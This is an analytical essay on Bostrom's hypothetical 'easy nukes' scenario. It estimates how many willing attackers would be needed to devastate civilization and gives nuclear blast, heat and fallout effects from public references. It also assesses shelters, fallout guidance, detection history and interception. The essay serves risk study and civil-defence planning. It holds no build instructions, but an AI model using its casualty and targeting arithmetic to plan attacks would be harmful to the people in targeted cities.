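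Mass killings are much smaller crimes, but their actual rate can be estimated. Since 1966, about 200 people in the United States have carried out public mass shootings that killed at least four victims. Nearly half a billion people have lived in the country during that time, so about 0.4 in every million have committed such a shooting. Murder-suicides are much more common, at perhaps one or two per million Americans every year, but most victims are the killer's partner or relatives.

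Airline pilots may be a better comparison, because each of them could kill a hundred or more people at work. In 2015 Andreas Lubitz flew a Germanwings airliner into the French Alps and killed the 149 others on board. Investigators have concluded that pilots deliberately caused at least five airliner crashes since 1990, although some of these findings are disputed. If roughly a million people have worked as airline pilots in that period, the rate is about five per million, even though the profession screens its members.

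One of the crude rates is above the 1.5 per million that the standard bomb requires, and the other is below it. This comparison is weak evidence, because killing a hundred people is very different from killing a hundred thousand, a suicidal pilot may hardly think about the passengers, and American gun laws are unusual. If only one in ten of these killers would have used a nuclear bomb, both rates would be below the requirement.

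The American shooters also accumulated over decades, at an average of three or four a year, which would scale to about a hundred a year for the world's present population. If each had a standard bomb instead of a gun, killing 15 per cent of humanity would take more than a century. But the world would lose about a hundred city centres a year, or ten if only one in ten attackers went through with it. The world economy probably could not survive the higher rate for long, and even the lower rate might empty the big cities.

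### How long would it take?

Sotos (2017) modeled how long a civilization lasts when E of its members are able to end it and each has a probability P of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that civilization survives t years is (1 − P)^(E×t). For small P, this is very close to e^(−E×P×t), which falls to one half after about 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years.

If a million people have the means to ruin a civilization, and each has a one in ten million chance of using it per year, the civilization's median survival time is seven years. Cutting the chance to one in a billion extends it to 700 years. Sotos used PubMed, a database of medical research, to estimate how many people might be able to misuse biotechnology. Even with optimistic assumptions about human behaviour, he calculated a median survival time of decades to centuries for human civilization. Only about one civilization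 in 10²⁴ would last 80 times the median, which he offers as a possible reason why nobody has heard from aliens.

In Sotos's model, a single attack ends a civilization, so at a hundred attacks a year, half of the civilizations would be gone within two and a half days. With easy nukes, the same rate would give society months or years to react between the first destroyed city and the thousandth.

Sotos's simplest assumptions fit easy nukes badly for the same reason. He keeps E and P constant and treats people's decisions as independent, which is reasonable when one attack ends civilization, because nobody is left to learn from it. If civilization survives the first attack, police can respond to it and others can copy it, so the number of attackers in the tenth year might be very different from the number in the first.

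### Do enough people want mass death?

The obvious objection to Bostrom is that hardly anybody wants to kill a hundred thousand strangers. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) argues that who holds the weapons could matter more than how many there are. It compares a world where virtually everyone has access to many world-destroying weapons with one where a quarter of the population has access to a single weapon. The second looks safer only if we ignore how likely the people in each world are to use the weapons. In the formula, universal access does no harm if p is zero.

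Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the real-world chance of terrorists destroying humanity is extremely low, at least in the near to medium term. They consider it "almost certain" that at least a handful of the 8 billion people alive will want to exterminate humanity, because of delusions, personal trauma or some private belief system. But they think a lone individual would find it much harder to do than a group would. A group's members usually need to share the motive, and few ideologies could persuade several people to end the world together.

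Easy nukes would remove this protection, because each attacker could work alone. But a handful of attackers would still be far too few to ruin a civilization. The number of people who want humanity to end is probably too small for Bostrom's scenario by a factor of a thousand or more.

Attackers could ruin a civilization without intending to, because each needs only a reason to destroy one city. Such reasons are much more common than a wish to ruin civilization. The Nakam group, which planned to poison German cities in 1945, wanted revenge on only one nation. Rebels in a civil war might destroy the enemy's capital for reasons that many of their neighbours would share. Bostrom's argument also holds if very few people would carry out such an attack. At 1.5 per million, a city of a million people would contain one or two of them, even if everyone else were peaceful.

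Imitation could raise the number of attacks. In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper hijacked an American airliner, collected $200,000 and parachuted out. About fifteen people attempted similar hijackings the following year. Suppose each nuclear attack inspires r further attacks on average. Then A original attacks lead to A × (1 + r + r² + …), or A ÷ (1 − r), in total. The total is twice A if r is 0.5 and ten times A if r is 0.9. If r reaches 1, the attacks continue until there are no willing attackers or no cities left. Nobody knows what r would be for nuclear bombs, though the horror of the first attack would surely put some people off.

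Extortion and curiosity would lead to more explosions. Extortionists would rather be paid than detonate a bomb, so not every one of them would destroy a city. But if thousands of people made threats, some would have to carry them out to be believed, and others would make mistakes. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Kallenborn and Ackerman quote, warns that with millions of fingers on the button of a doomsday machine, one person's error could be enough to cause catastrophe. Easy nukes could also go off by accident, for instance if a curious teenager followed the instructions without quite believing they would work.

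These replies make hundreds of attacks over a few years quite believable. Killing 15 per cent of humanity with standard bombs would take at least 12,300 attacks, which is much less believable unless imitation runs out of control or governments collapse.

### What if there were half as many?

Bostrom argues that reducing the small number of people who pose this danger, perhaps through better mental health care or less hatred, would help surprisingly little. He estimates that halving this "apocalyptic residual" might reduce the total risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent.

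Suppose a technology that hasn't been invented yet makes it easy for an average person to kill at least a million people. Bostrom thinks it is about equally likely that the person could kill one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone alive. The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization is then just as uncertain, and could be anywhere from one to many thousands.

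Cutting the residual from 8,000 people to 4,000 makes a difference only if the number of attackers needed to ruin civilization lies between those two figures. If one attacker is enough, civilization is still doomed, and if it takes 100,000, there was no danger to begin with. A factor of two is about 0.3 of an order of magnitude (a factor of ten), so if the possible requirements are spread evenly over three orders of magnitude, the halving covers 10 per cent of the range, and over six orders it covers 5 per cent.

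This works only because the number of attackers required is unknown. For easy nukes with the standard bomb, the formula gives that number, and halving p halves the deaths. A fall from 2 willing people per million to 1 would cut the toll from 20 per cent of humanity to 10 per cent, saving about 800 million lives and keeping the toll below Bostrom's threshold. If each bomb were so powerful that a few hundred attackers were enough, the same halving would still leave 8,200 of them. Bostrom doubts that anything short of re-engineering human nature worldwide could reduce the number of willing attackers enough to remove such a threat.

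## Why can a city not be shielded from a nuclear explosion?

If nobody can do much about the number of willing attackers, a government might try to lower k, the number of people each bomb kills. Bostrom is mostly right to doubt that protective technology could lower k far enough, though the main obstacle is how little time people would have to take cover. An ordinary basement, however, protects people from fallout very well.

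### What the explosion does

The standard reference is Glasstone and Dolan's *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1977), a US government handbook based on Hiroshima, Nagasaki and later bomb tests. It estimates that a bomb exploding in the air releases roughly half of its energy as blast, about 35 per cent as heat and the other 15 per cent as nuclear radiation. About a third of the radiation is released in the first minute, and the rest comes later from fallout.

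The energy is divided differently when the bomb explodes on the ground, as the standard bomb does. Some of it digs a crater and shakes the earth, and only about half as much spreads out as heat than in an air burst. The blast is stronger very close to the bomb but does not reach as far. The total radioactivity is about the same, but much more of it falls nearby.

The heat flash arrives first, at the speed of light. For a 15-kiloton air burst, it carries about 6 million kilowatt-hours, roughly the yearly electricity use of 600 American homes, and most of it comes out within a couple of seconds. It burns exposed skin and sets fire to curtains, paper and dry wood. Anything opaque shields whoever is behind it from the flash. Even so, Glasstone and Dolan report a rough estimate that burns of all kinds caused about half of the deaths in Japan, where people were wearing light summer clothes.

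Gamma rays and neutrons arrive with the flash and pass easily through wooden walls. Within a kilometre of the point directly below the Hiroshima explosion, they probably killed over half of the people in Japanese-style houses. They rarely killed people in concrete buildings at the same distance. Air absorbs this radiation over a few kilometres, and *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I* notes that people close enough to receive a lethal dose were more likely to die at once from the blast or the flash.

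The blast wave comes next, a sudden jump in air pressure followed by a violent wind. Engineers measure its strength by overpressure, the pressure above normal, in pounds per square inch (psi). The wave from a 20-kiloton air burst travels one mile in about three seconds and two miles in about seven and a half. It also bends around obstacles, so a hill that blocks the flash does little to protect the buildings behind it. A wall around a city would do even less, particularly if the bomb were already inside.

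The flash starts fires, and so do overturned stoves and broken gas pipes. In Hiroshima the fires merged into one mass fire. The blast had broken the water pipes and filled the streets with rubble, so firefighters could do very little.

Fallout comes last. An explosion on the ground sucks up earth, which mixes with the bomb's radioactive remains and drifts down over the following minutes and hours, mostly downwind. A bomb hidden in a van or a cellar would produce a lot of fallout this way. According to Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a reproduction of a 1979 report to the US Congress, immediate fallout is negligible when a bomb explodes higher than the radius of its fireball.

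### From pressure to deaths

The distance at which a given overpressure occurs grows with the cube root of the yield:

distance = distance for 1 kiloton × W^(1/3)

Here W is the yield in kilotons. The area inside that distance grows with W^(2/3). At 15 kilotons, the distances are about 2.5 times and the areas about 6 times those at 1 kiloton. A one-megaton hydrogen bomb has 67 times the energy of the standard bomb, but its blast reaches only 4 times as far and covers 16 times the area.

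The table gives approximate distances for the standard bomb on the ground. The typical effects are from Glasstone and Dolan and a general guide on Atomic Archive.

| Overpressure | Distance | Houses | Concrete buildings | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 psi | 3 km | Windows shatter, light damage | Windows shatter | Cuts from flying glass |
| 5 psi | 1.1 km | Ordinary wooden and brick houses collapse | Many suffer serious damage, while some low reinforced ones survive | Nearly everyone has injuries and many die; winds of 260 km/h |
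| 20 psi | 0.5 km | Nothing usable remains | Even heavily built ones suffer severe damage or collapse | Most die; winds of 800 km/h |

Much of this comes from houses that the US government built in the Nevada desert and exposed to nuclear tests in 1953 and 1955. Glasstone and Dolan report that at 5 psi, the ground floor of a two-storey wooden house disintegrated and the upper floor dropped onto the wreckage. An identical house stayed standing at 1.7 psi. A single-storey house of reinforced concrete panels survived 5 psi and needed little more than new doors and windows.

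The human body tolerates pressure better than most buildings do. Lung damage starts at around 12 psi, and pressure alone kills half of those exposed at about 62 psi. People die at much lower pressures because buildings fall on them, glass hits them or the wind throws them. In one test, a blast of 5.3 psi threw a standing 75-kilogram dummy at 6.4 metres per second, about the speed at which hitting a hard, flat surface starts to kill.

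These distances do not give a death toll, since some people survive close to the bomb and others die far from it. A more useful number is the lethal area, meaning the area that would normally contain as many people as the bomb kills. It can be worked out from Glasstone and Dolan's figures for Hiroshima by dividing the deaths in each zone by the population density there:

- Within 0.6 miles of the centre, 26,700 deaths at 25,800 people per square mile gives 1.03 square miles.
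- From 0.6 to 1.6 miles, 39,600 deaths at 22,700 per square mile gives 1.74 square miles.
- From 1.6 to 3.1 miles, 1,700 deaths at 3,500 per square mile gives 0.49 square miles.

The total is 3.27 square miles, or about 8.5 square kilometres, for a bomb that explodes in the air. Glasstone and Dolan multiply the damage distances for buildings by three quarters when the bomb explodes on the ground, which reduces the areas to nine sixteenths. If deaths follow the same rule, the lethal area of the standard bomb is about 4.8 square kilometres.

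The lethal area of 4.8 square kilometres is a rough estimate, because deaths from burns and radiation need not shrink in the same proportion as damage to buildings, and it leaves out fallout. But the death rates of Toon and colleagues imply a similar area, 4.2 square kilometres. Manhattan had about 26,500 residents per square kilometre in 1970, so 4.8 square kilometres would have held about 127,000 people, somewhat more than the 100,000 deaths assumed for the standard bomb. For a one-megaton bomb, the cube-root rule gives a lethal area of nearly 80 square kilometres.

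### What strong walls can do

In Hiroshima, half of the people in a sample of concrete buildings survived at an average distance of 190 metres from the point below the explosion. The distance at which half survived was 1.3 kilometres for the population as a whole and 2.1 kilometres for school staff who were outdoors.

Another study covered 1,600 people who were in reinforced concrete buildings in Hiroshima and Nagasaki, about 500 to 1,200 metres from ground zero. They had received no warning or advice on where to stand. In the buildings with moderate damage, 14 per cent died outright and 47 per cent reported no injury. Among people in the open at those distances, 90 to 100 per cent died.

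These results would be a good argument for rebuilding cities in concrete if every bomb exploded high in the air. The Hiroshima bomb exploded about 580 metres up, so even the people directly below it were more than half a kilometre away. A bomb in the street would put far higher pressure on the nearest buildings. Even in Japan, 88 per cent of the people in the two closest concrete buildings in the study died.

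Purpose-built shelters protect people much better. Glasstone and Dolan list a buried concrete arch, with walls 20 centimetres thick and just over a metre of earth on top, that collapses only at 220 to 280 psi. By the usual formulas for a ground burst, the standard bomb produces that much pressure out to about 200 metres, an area of about 0.12 square kilometres. If everyone were inside such an arch, the blast would kill people over roughly one fortieth of the normal lethal area. But the shelters would need more earth to keep out the radiation at that distance, and the jolt through the ground could injure people even if the roof held.

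Military structures are even stronger. American missile silos are usually estimated to withstand around 2,000 psi, so the standard bomb would have to explode within about 100 metres to destroy one. The command centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado has some 600 metres of granite above it. No physical law rules out surviving a nuclear explosion at close range.

Switzerland has tried to give this kind of protection to everybody. Under a 1963 law, each of its 9 million residents is guaranteed a place in a shelter, according to Reuters' *Switzerland plans revamp of Cold War-era nuclear bunker network* (2024). *Modification de l'ordonnance sur la protection civile*, an explanatory report from BABS, the Swiss civil protection office, reaffirms that the place should be close to home. The ordinary Swiss shelter is designed to withstand about 14.5 psi. The standard bomb's blast exceeds that pressure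 out to about 600 metres, so a fully occupied network would cut the lethal area from 4.8 square kilometres to a little over one.

It does this quite cheaply. Before the rules changed in 2026, the owner of a new home without a shelter paid at most 800 Swiss francs into a public fund for each missing place. According to the Swiss Times' *Federal Council wants to modernize ageing shelters due to wars*, around 880 million francs from these payments, or almost 100 francs per resident, are available to maintain and renew the population's shelters. The network needs the money because some of the structures are over 40 years old, and their ventilation equipment and filters are wearing out. A separate programme for command posts and civil defence facilities will cost about 220 million francs over 15 years, according to BABS's *Faktenblatt Umsetzung Konzept Schutzbauten* (2025).

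In 1957 the Gaither committee, which advised President Eisenhower, proposed a similar national programme of fallout shelters for the United States. It would have cost around $25 billion, or roughly $145 per American (some $1,700 in today's money). Eisenhower did not adopt it, and the shelters would have offered much less protection against blast than the Swiss ones.

### Nobody would be inside

These shelters protect only people who are inside when the bomb goes off. Swiss households mostly use theirs for storage and would have five days to clear them after a government order. This makes sense in a country that expects a crisis before a war. Even a surprise missile attack from another continent would leave about half an hour between launch and explosion.

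People would have no time to take shelter from a hidden bomb unless somebody found it first. The blast would reach the edge of the lethal area less than three seconds after the flash, which is too little time to get down a flight of stairs, let alone from work to a shelter at home. People three kilometres away would have about seven seconds, enough to get away from a window. Doing so would prevent many injuries from glass, but it would not help anyone in the city centre.

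After the first few attacks, everyone would know that another bomb could go off at any time, but they could not live in shelters permanently. Swiss shelters provide about one square metre of floor per person, which is bearable for only a week or two. Sleeping underground would be easier to arrange, but an attacker could set off the bomb during the day, when people were above ground.

Even if a whole city were underground, with offices, schools and factories behind blast doors, its residents would need to bring in food and goods every day, and one of them could bring in a bomb. Walls built to keep out a blast would confine an explosion inside the city and make it deadlier. The city would have to search everyone at the doors, and its safety would depend on those searches, just as it would above ground.

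The share of people in shelters matters more than the strength of the walls. Suppose Swiss-style shelters would prevent three quarters of the deaths if everyone were inside. If a share f of people are inside when the bomb goes off, deaths per bomb fall from k to k × (1 − 0.75f). With everyone inside, killing 15 per cent of humanity would take 6 attackers per million people instead of 1.5. On an ordinary weekday f is close to zero, so the number needed would stay close to 1.5 per million.

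### The city itself

Shelters also leave the city outside them exposed. The Nevada tests included two houses with stronger frames and joints, which added about 10 per cent to the cost of building them. One suffered about as much damage at 2.6 psi as an ordinary house did at 1.7 psi. Such strengthening would usefully shrink the area with this level of damage, by about 40 per cent, but the other strengthened house was beyond economic repair at 4 psi.

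Heavier construction keeps the walls standing but does not protect what is inside. In Hiroshima, the outer walls of an exceptionally strong earthquake-resistant building about 200 metres from ground zero were hardly damaged, but the blast came through the windows and fire gutted the interior. A modern office tower with glass walls would suffer more damage.

Pipes and cables are even harder to protect, because a city needs them everywhere. The blast snaps the poles that carry power and telephone lines. Rigid sewers and drains near the surface break when the ground moves, and fuel tanks lift off their foundations and leak. A hospital that survived intact could still be left without water, electricity or a clear access road.

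The destruction of buildings and equipment matters more for Bostrom's economic threshold than the deaths do. Even if every resident of a port survived in a bunker, the cranes, warehouses and offices would be gone, and fallout from a ground burst would keep people from rebuilding them for some time. Full shelters could therefore make it four times as hard for attackers to kill 15 per cent of humanity, but would hardly change the number of bombs needed to halve world output.

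### Is it just too expensive?

The usual objection to shelters is that attack is cheaper than protection, and with easy nukes the difference is enormous. Suppose sheltering one person costs $1,000, which is optimistic, since digging under an existing city costs much more than adding a basement to a new house. Sheltering the 100,000 people whom one standard bomb would kill would then cost $100 million, while the bomb, made of glass, metal and a battery, might cost $1,000 at most.

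The attacker also chooses which city to bomb, so a government must pay to shelter everyone in every city. At $1,000 per person, sheltering the world's 3.7 billion city dwellers would cost $3.7 trillion. The 12,300 standard bombs needed to kill 15 per cent of humanity would cost about $12 million, or 300,000 times less.

This ratio matters less than whether the defender can afford the total, because attackers in Bostrom's scenario are not trying to outspend anyone. The defender probably can. The total of $3.7 trillion is about 3 per cent of one year's world output and less than two years of the world's military spending, and the shelters would last for decades. A world that had just lost ten cities would pay that without much argument. The greater burden would come after construction, if billions of people had to spend their lives indoors and underground for the shelters to be of any use.

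### Fallout is different

Sheltering is most useful against fallout, the radioactive dust that comes down after the explosion. The lack of warning hardly matters here, because people outside the zone of severe blast damage typically have ten minutes or more before the fallout arrives. They need a lot of concrete, brick or earth between themselves and the dust that settles on roofs and streets, but they don't need a blast door or a special bunker. Many cities already have thousands of suitable buildings.

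People sheltering from fallout don't need to stay inside for long. As a rule of thumb, the radiation from fallout drops to a tenth each time its age increases sevenfold. If the level is 100 units one hour after the explosion, it will be about 10 after seven hours and about 1 after two days. Most of the danger is therefore in the first day, when people are most tempted to drive away or fetch their children from school. Those who do may be stuck in traffic during the worst hours, in a car that offers little protection.

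US federal advice is based on this. The main document is the Federal Emergency Management Agency's planning guidance for a nuclear detonation. The third edition (FEMA, 2022) extended the guidance to larger bombs and explosions in the air, and added a chapter on the system that sends emergency alerts to the public. A factsheet, FEMA's *Planning Guidance for Response to a Nuclear Detonation, Third Edition* (2024), still presents that edition. Homeland Security Digital Library's *Planning for the First 72 Hours After a Nuclear Detonation* describes a 2023 companion guide to the first three days. The first action on the guide's list is to send an immediate alert telling people to get inside.

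Much of the research behind this advice comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Buddemeier and Dillon (2009) recommended finding adequate shelter early and leaving only once the authorities know which way is safe. A shelter is adequate if it cuts the radiation dose to roughly a tenth or less. The best places are below ground or in the middle of a large building. According to the laboratory's training slides, many American homes fall short, and people in them should go to a better building if they can reach one within 15 minutes.

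Sheltering from fallout could save many lives. The Center for Health Security's *Rad Resilient City Initiative* reports that, in federal modelling of a 10-kiloton bomb exploding on the ground in Los Angeles, 280,000 people could be saved if everyone at risk quickly went to a shallow basement or somewhere equally protective. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives similar figures from modelling led by Livermore. Fallout would cause about 285,000 casualties if nobody took shelter, and even minimal protection, such as a car, would reduce this to 125,000.

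Buddemeier and Dillon use "casualties" to mean injuries and deaths together. If the Los Angeles figures follow the same definition, some of the 280,000 would have been ill rather than dead, and the number of lives saved would be smaller. *Determining optimal fallout shelter times following a nuclear detonation* (Dillon, 2014) estimates that 10,000 to 100,000 people could be saved from fatal exposure after one small bomb in a major city. Dillon's *Shelter-Evacuation Products*, a later Livermore report, says that the right response in the first hours and days may save more than 100,000.

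All of these estimates assume that people will follow instructions that few have ever been given. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thinks the hard part is educating the public without frightening it, and says that political obstacles held up an attempt by the Obama administration to plan for such a disaster. But even at the low end of Dillon's range, a text message and some public education would save many lives, and very few other measures against nuclear weapons would do as much at so little cost.

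In a world of easy nukes, good sheltering could prevent most of the tens of thousands of radiation deaths that Toon and colleagues estimated for each bomb. It would not prevent the larger number of deaths they attribute to blast and fire. Sheltering would also work less well after the hundredth bomb than after the first, because the Livermore plan assumes that somebody can measure the fallout, tell people when to leave and take them in somewhere else. A country can do this much better when the rest of it is still intact.

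So Bostrom's doubt about protective technology holds for the case his argument depends on, a bomb hidden in a working city. Nobody knows how to keep most people near such an explosion alive, or their district usable, while letting them live ordinary lives above ground. A few hundred metres further out, survival can depend on the type of building people are in. Several kilometres downwind, where the blast does little more than break windows, almost everyone could survive the fallout by staying in a basement for a day.

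## Could the bomb be found or stopped before it explodes?

A government that cannot shield a city could still try to intercept the bomb on the way or find it once it has been hidden. American scientists considered both options within months of Hiroshima. They expected interception to fail too often and had even less hope of finding a hidden bomb.

### Oppenheimer's screwdriver

On 5 December 1945 a senator asked Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, whether the United States had detectors that could find one at the border. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Block That Bomb*, Oppenheimer replied that the radiation was not very penetrating and that the rest of the weapon might hide most of it. He said that if someone hired him to search the cellars of Washington, his most important tool "would be a screwdriver to open the crates and look".

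The physicist Edward Condon, scientific adviser to the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945), wrote about hidden bombs a few months later in *One World or None*, the Federation of American Scientists' book of essays. Time's review of the book, *World War III Preview*, quotes his remark that the equivalent of twenty thousand tons of TNT could now sit "under the counter of a candy store". A target would be safe only if nobody could get within a mile of it, and Condon thought that guarding against such sabotage would take a police state.

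Louis Ridenour, a radar expert, wrote the chapter on bombs that arrive by air. According to Time's summary of the chapter, a good proportion of these bombs would reach their targets despite the most elaborate precautions, and a few would be enough. The Federation of American Scientists later credited him with foreseeing cruise missiles and the difficulty of missile defense.

Some military leaders were more hopeful. In November 1945, Scientific American reported General Henry Arnold's view that every new weapon leads to a defense, and that the atomic bomb should be no exception. Admiral Chester Nimitz had said much the same in a speech that October. But after five centuries of firearms, bullets were still killing enormous numbers of people. Armies had found ways to reduce the harm from bullets and ordinary explosives, which helped because each shot or shell did limited damage.

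The strategist Bernard Brodie saw no good reason to expect a specific defense either. *Implications for Military Policy* (Brodie, 1946) proposed relying on retaliation instead, because an aggressor that saw a good chance of losing its own cities would have little to gain by attacking. Brodie called the worry that a victim might not know its attacker "almost too preposterous to be worth answering", because only two or three great powers could be suspects. If nuclear bombs were easy to build, the suspects would include most of the adult population.

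### How many bombs would get through?

Britain's defense against the German V-1, a small pilotless aircraft carrying about 850 kilograms of explosive, shows how much a defense can improve. On the night of 15 June 1944, Germany launched 244 V-1s against London. British fighters, guns and balloons brought down 33, and 70 landed on the city, according to Alexander in the Royal Air Force's journal. By August, new radars and shells that exploded near their targets allowed the gun batteries to stop 60 to 80 per cent of the V-1s that flew toward them, according to *Fail* in The National Interest.

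Each V-1 that reached London killed two or three people on average, so the city could survive those the guns missed. If 100 aircraft had carried the standard bomb instead, a defense that stopped 80 per cent would have let 20 through, enough to kill about 2 million people. *Candor about the Art of Defense I* quotes a much lower estimate from the early 1950s, that the United States might intercept 20 or 30 per cent of an attack.

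If a defense stops each bomb with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that it stops all n bombs is qⁿ. The table applies this to 100 bombs. The last column gives the number of willing attackers per million people needed to kill 15 per cent of humanity with standard bombs. This number is 1.5 if the defense stops no bombs.

| Share of bombs stopped | Expected to get through, out of 100 | Chance of stopping all 100 | Willing attackers needed |
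|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 20 | 1 in 5 billion | 7.5 per million |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 1 in 38,000 | 15 per million |
| 99 per cent | 1 | 37 per cent | 150 per million |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.1 | 90 per cent | 1,500 per million |

A country that wants to lose no cities therefore needs a nearly perfect defense. A less effective defense could still keep deaths below Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity. If it stopped 99 per cent of easy nukes, about 1.2 million people worldwide would have to attack before deaths reached that level. Attackers would still destroy a city now and then, but civilization could probably survive that. The table assumes that each attacker tries only once. Someone who escaped after every failure and tried again would have a better than even chance of success within seven attempts, even against a defense that stopped 90 per cent of bombs.

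Missile defense also has trouble with large attacks. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, use a simple model of missiles fired at a warship, in which the expected number of hits is

hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Here A is the number of attacking missiles and D is the number of interceptors, divided equally among the missiles. P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its target, and Q is the chance that a surviving missile hits the ship. Suppose P is 80 per cent and Q is 1. With two interceptors for each missile, 4 per cent of the missiles get through, so 4 out of 100 hit the ship. If both sides build ten times as many, 40 hit it. The defender could in theory launch enough interceptors to stop every missile, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this would work, because the interceptors would get in each other's way.

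The United States is still trying to improve its missile defenses. The plans for Golden Dome, which President Trump announced in 2025, cover ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles and include interceptors in space. Such a system can work only against weapons that fly, so even a perfect one would not stop an easy nuke that someone built in a rented room near the target.

### What detectors look for

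Real nuclear weapons are easier to find than Bostrom's because they contain radioactive fissile material, which gives off neutrons and gamma rays (similar to X-rays). Plutonium always produces many neutrons, but enriched uranium gives off much less radiation. In the 1950s, a detector had to be within a few feet of uranium to detect it.

The American government began searching seriously for such detectors in 1950, the year after the first Soviet nuclear test. It called the research Project Screwdriver, presumably after Oppenheimer's answer. This led to Project Doorstop, a secret operation to screen travellers and their luggage for uranium and plutonium. Air & Space Magazine describes it as the first effort to screen air passengers for security. The main detectors were steel cabinets about the size of an office desk, and customs officers had only six at first.

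The planners decided where to put the six detectors by asking how the Soviet Union would smuggle a bomb. They expected it to use very few bombs, keep them under strict control and trust only senior diplomats with the parts. Soviet-bloc diplomats could enter the country at only a few places, mostly in New York, so five detectors went to New York's airport and piers and the sixth to San Antonio, Texas. Secrecy was essential because the Soviets could have chosen another route if they had known about the detectors. Dockworkers told reporters about the mysterious cabinets a day after they appeared on the piers, but the story soon faded, and the details stayed secret until 2010.

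As far as anyone knows, the detectors found no bombs in 16 years. They did respond to uranium ore, slightly radioactive recording tape and quack medical devices containing radium. One man had brought radioactive capsules that he meant to drop into water and drink.

They also went off for several diplomatic bags, which still entered the country because customs officers were not allowed to open them. One bag, carried by an Israeli diplomat, weighed 70 pounds and gave off both neutrons and gamma rays. Its contents remain unknown. Soviet-bloc diplomats set off the alarms at least twice. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover wanted the power to inspect such bags, or at least to detain and expel the couriers. The State Department refused because it wanted to protect the privileges of American diplomats abroad.

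Passive detectors, which only measure the radiation that reaches them, are still the main tool against nuclear smuggling. American officials run nearly all incoming sea containers past them. Anna Erickson, a nuclear engineer at Georgia Tech, told Air & Space Magazine that enriched uranium is hard to find with these detectors, particularly deep inside a large container of mixed goods. Its faint radiation is hard to tell apart from the natural background. Harmless cargo such as cat litter, fertilizer and bananas can also set off alarms.

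Active detectors, which send neutrons or high-energy photons into the cargo, may do better. These particles would split some nuclei in any hidden uranium or plutonium and produce a burst of radiation. Hoover wanted such a detector in the 1950s, but it would have needed an accelerator 70 feet long, and its beam would have endangered bystanders. The equipment is much smaller now, and one day it might scan a passing container ship from half a mile away.

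None of this would help against a bomb made of glass, metal and a battery, which would be no more radioactive than other household objects until it exploded. A beam might conceivably produce a telltale signal from the metal, but unless the metal was unusual, every saucepan or radiator made of it would produce the same signal.

### Searching every room

Inspectors could still look for the bomb itself, as Oppenheimer suggested. Someone who opened a crate in 1945 and found an atomic bomb would have known it was unusual. But an easy nuke would be made of household items, and only their arrangement would distinguish it from a crate of ordinary goods.

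The inspectors would also have to arrive at the right time. Suppose a city of a million people has 400,000 homes, and two inspectors need half an hour to search each one. Searching every home once a day would take 50,000 inspectors working eight-hour shifts, or one resident in twenty. Searching offices, garages and vans would take even more inspectors. If the bomb takes only an afternoon to make, even daily searches would hardly ever catch an attacker who started work as soon as the inspectors left.

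They would also make mistakes. If they wrongly reported a bomb in one of every 10,000 searches, the city would have 40 false alarms a day, or about 14,600 a year. The city would probably contain only one or two real attackers. After a few months, many inspectors would no longer expect an alarm to be real.

Checkpoints at the city limits would be less intrusive, but everything an attacker needs would already be inside the city. Doorstop had a plausible route to watch because the Soviet Union would have had to bring the material into the country. Easy nukes would also involve thousands of independent attackers instead of one government that wanted strict control over its bombs.

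In 1955 Congress offered rewards of up to $500,000 for information about nuclear smugglers, and the offer still stands. Such rewards could also be used against easy nukes without new technology, because a tip-off does not depend on detecting radiation. But somebody else has to know about the plan, which is much less likely when one person can do all the work.

### Would more investment help?

The history of the V-1 suggests that a defense can improve quickly if enough people work on it. Garfinkel and Dafoe studied how the balance between offense and defense changes when both sides invest more. They found that in several kinds of conflict, the extra investment first helps the attacker and later helps the defender.

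Their simplest example is a computer system with N hidden flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds and fixes D. On average, the attacker can then use A × (N − D) ÷ N flaws. With ten flaws, that average is 0.9 if each side finds one, rises to 2.5 if each finds five, and falls back to 0.9 if each finds nine. It reaches zero once the defender finds all ten.

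Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that are enough to produce this pattern. In the case of easy nukes, the attacker could strike from any room or vehicle where someone can put the parts together, and defending a room would mean watching it closely enough to stop that from happening. The conditions then become:

- Full protection works in any one place. This is plausible, since a guard in the room could stop the attacker.
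- At lower levels of spending, the attacker can find a place without enough protection. This is clearly true.
- The overall attack fails if it fails everywhere and does real damage if it succeeds anywhere. This is also true, though one destroyed city is far from the ruin of civilization.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully protect every place.

The last condition is the difficult one because meeting it would mean watching every room and vehicle in the world, all the time. Better detectors at ports would fall far short of that. In this model, enough investment does eventually make the defender safe, but only if it funds the kind of surveillance that Bostrom proposes.

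The result also assumes that defenders invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about companies that neglect their computer security, and it would also apply to a state too poor or disorganized to watch its population. More investment doesn't always favour the defender, either. In the model of cyber conflict in *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), the defender's spending raises the return on the attacker's spending, so the defender's early advantage can shrink. Something similar might happen with surveillance, because the more a state relied on its cameras, the more an attacker would gain by learning to fool them.

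### The case for building defenses first

Bostrom's general policy for getting defenses in time, which he calls differential technological development, is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first or soon afterwards. Even delaying the danger briefly can help if each month without a defense carries a serious risk. He admits that the policy makes no sense if every invention comes as a complete surprise, because nobody would know what to speed up. Easy nukes would be close to that case, because before Szilard's discovery nobody would have had a reason to spend money on protection against glass and batteries.

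Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a more ambitious case in *d/acc* (2025), short for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants people to develop technologies that make defense easier without giving central authorities more power. He rejects Bostrom's picture of a world where everyone wears a surveillance device, because the people at the center are often the source of the danger. He also argues against simply holding technology back. He says nuclear non-proliferation has worked so far, but such strategies "cannot work forever".

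Buterin's examples include cleaner indoor air and vaccines that many laboratories could make. These protect people without anyone having to identify the attacker, and they are useful even if no attack comes. He has not offered a comparable defense against a nuclear explosion in a city.

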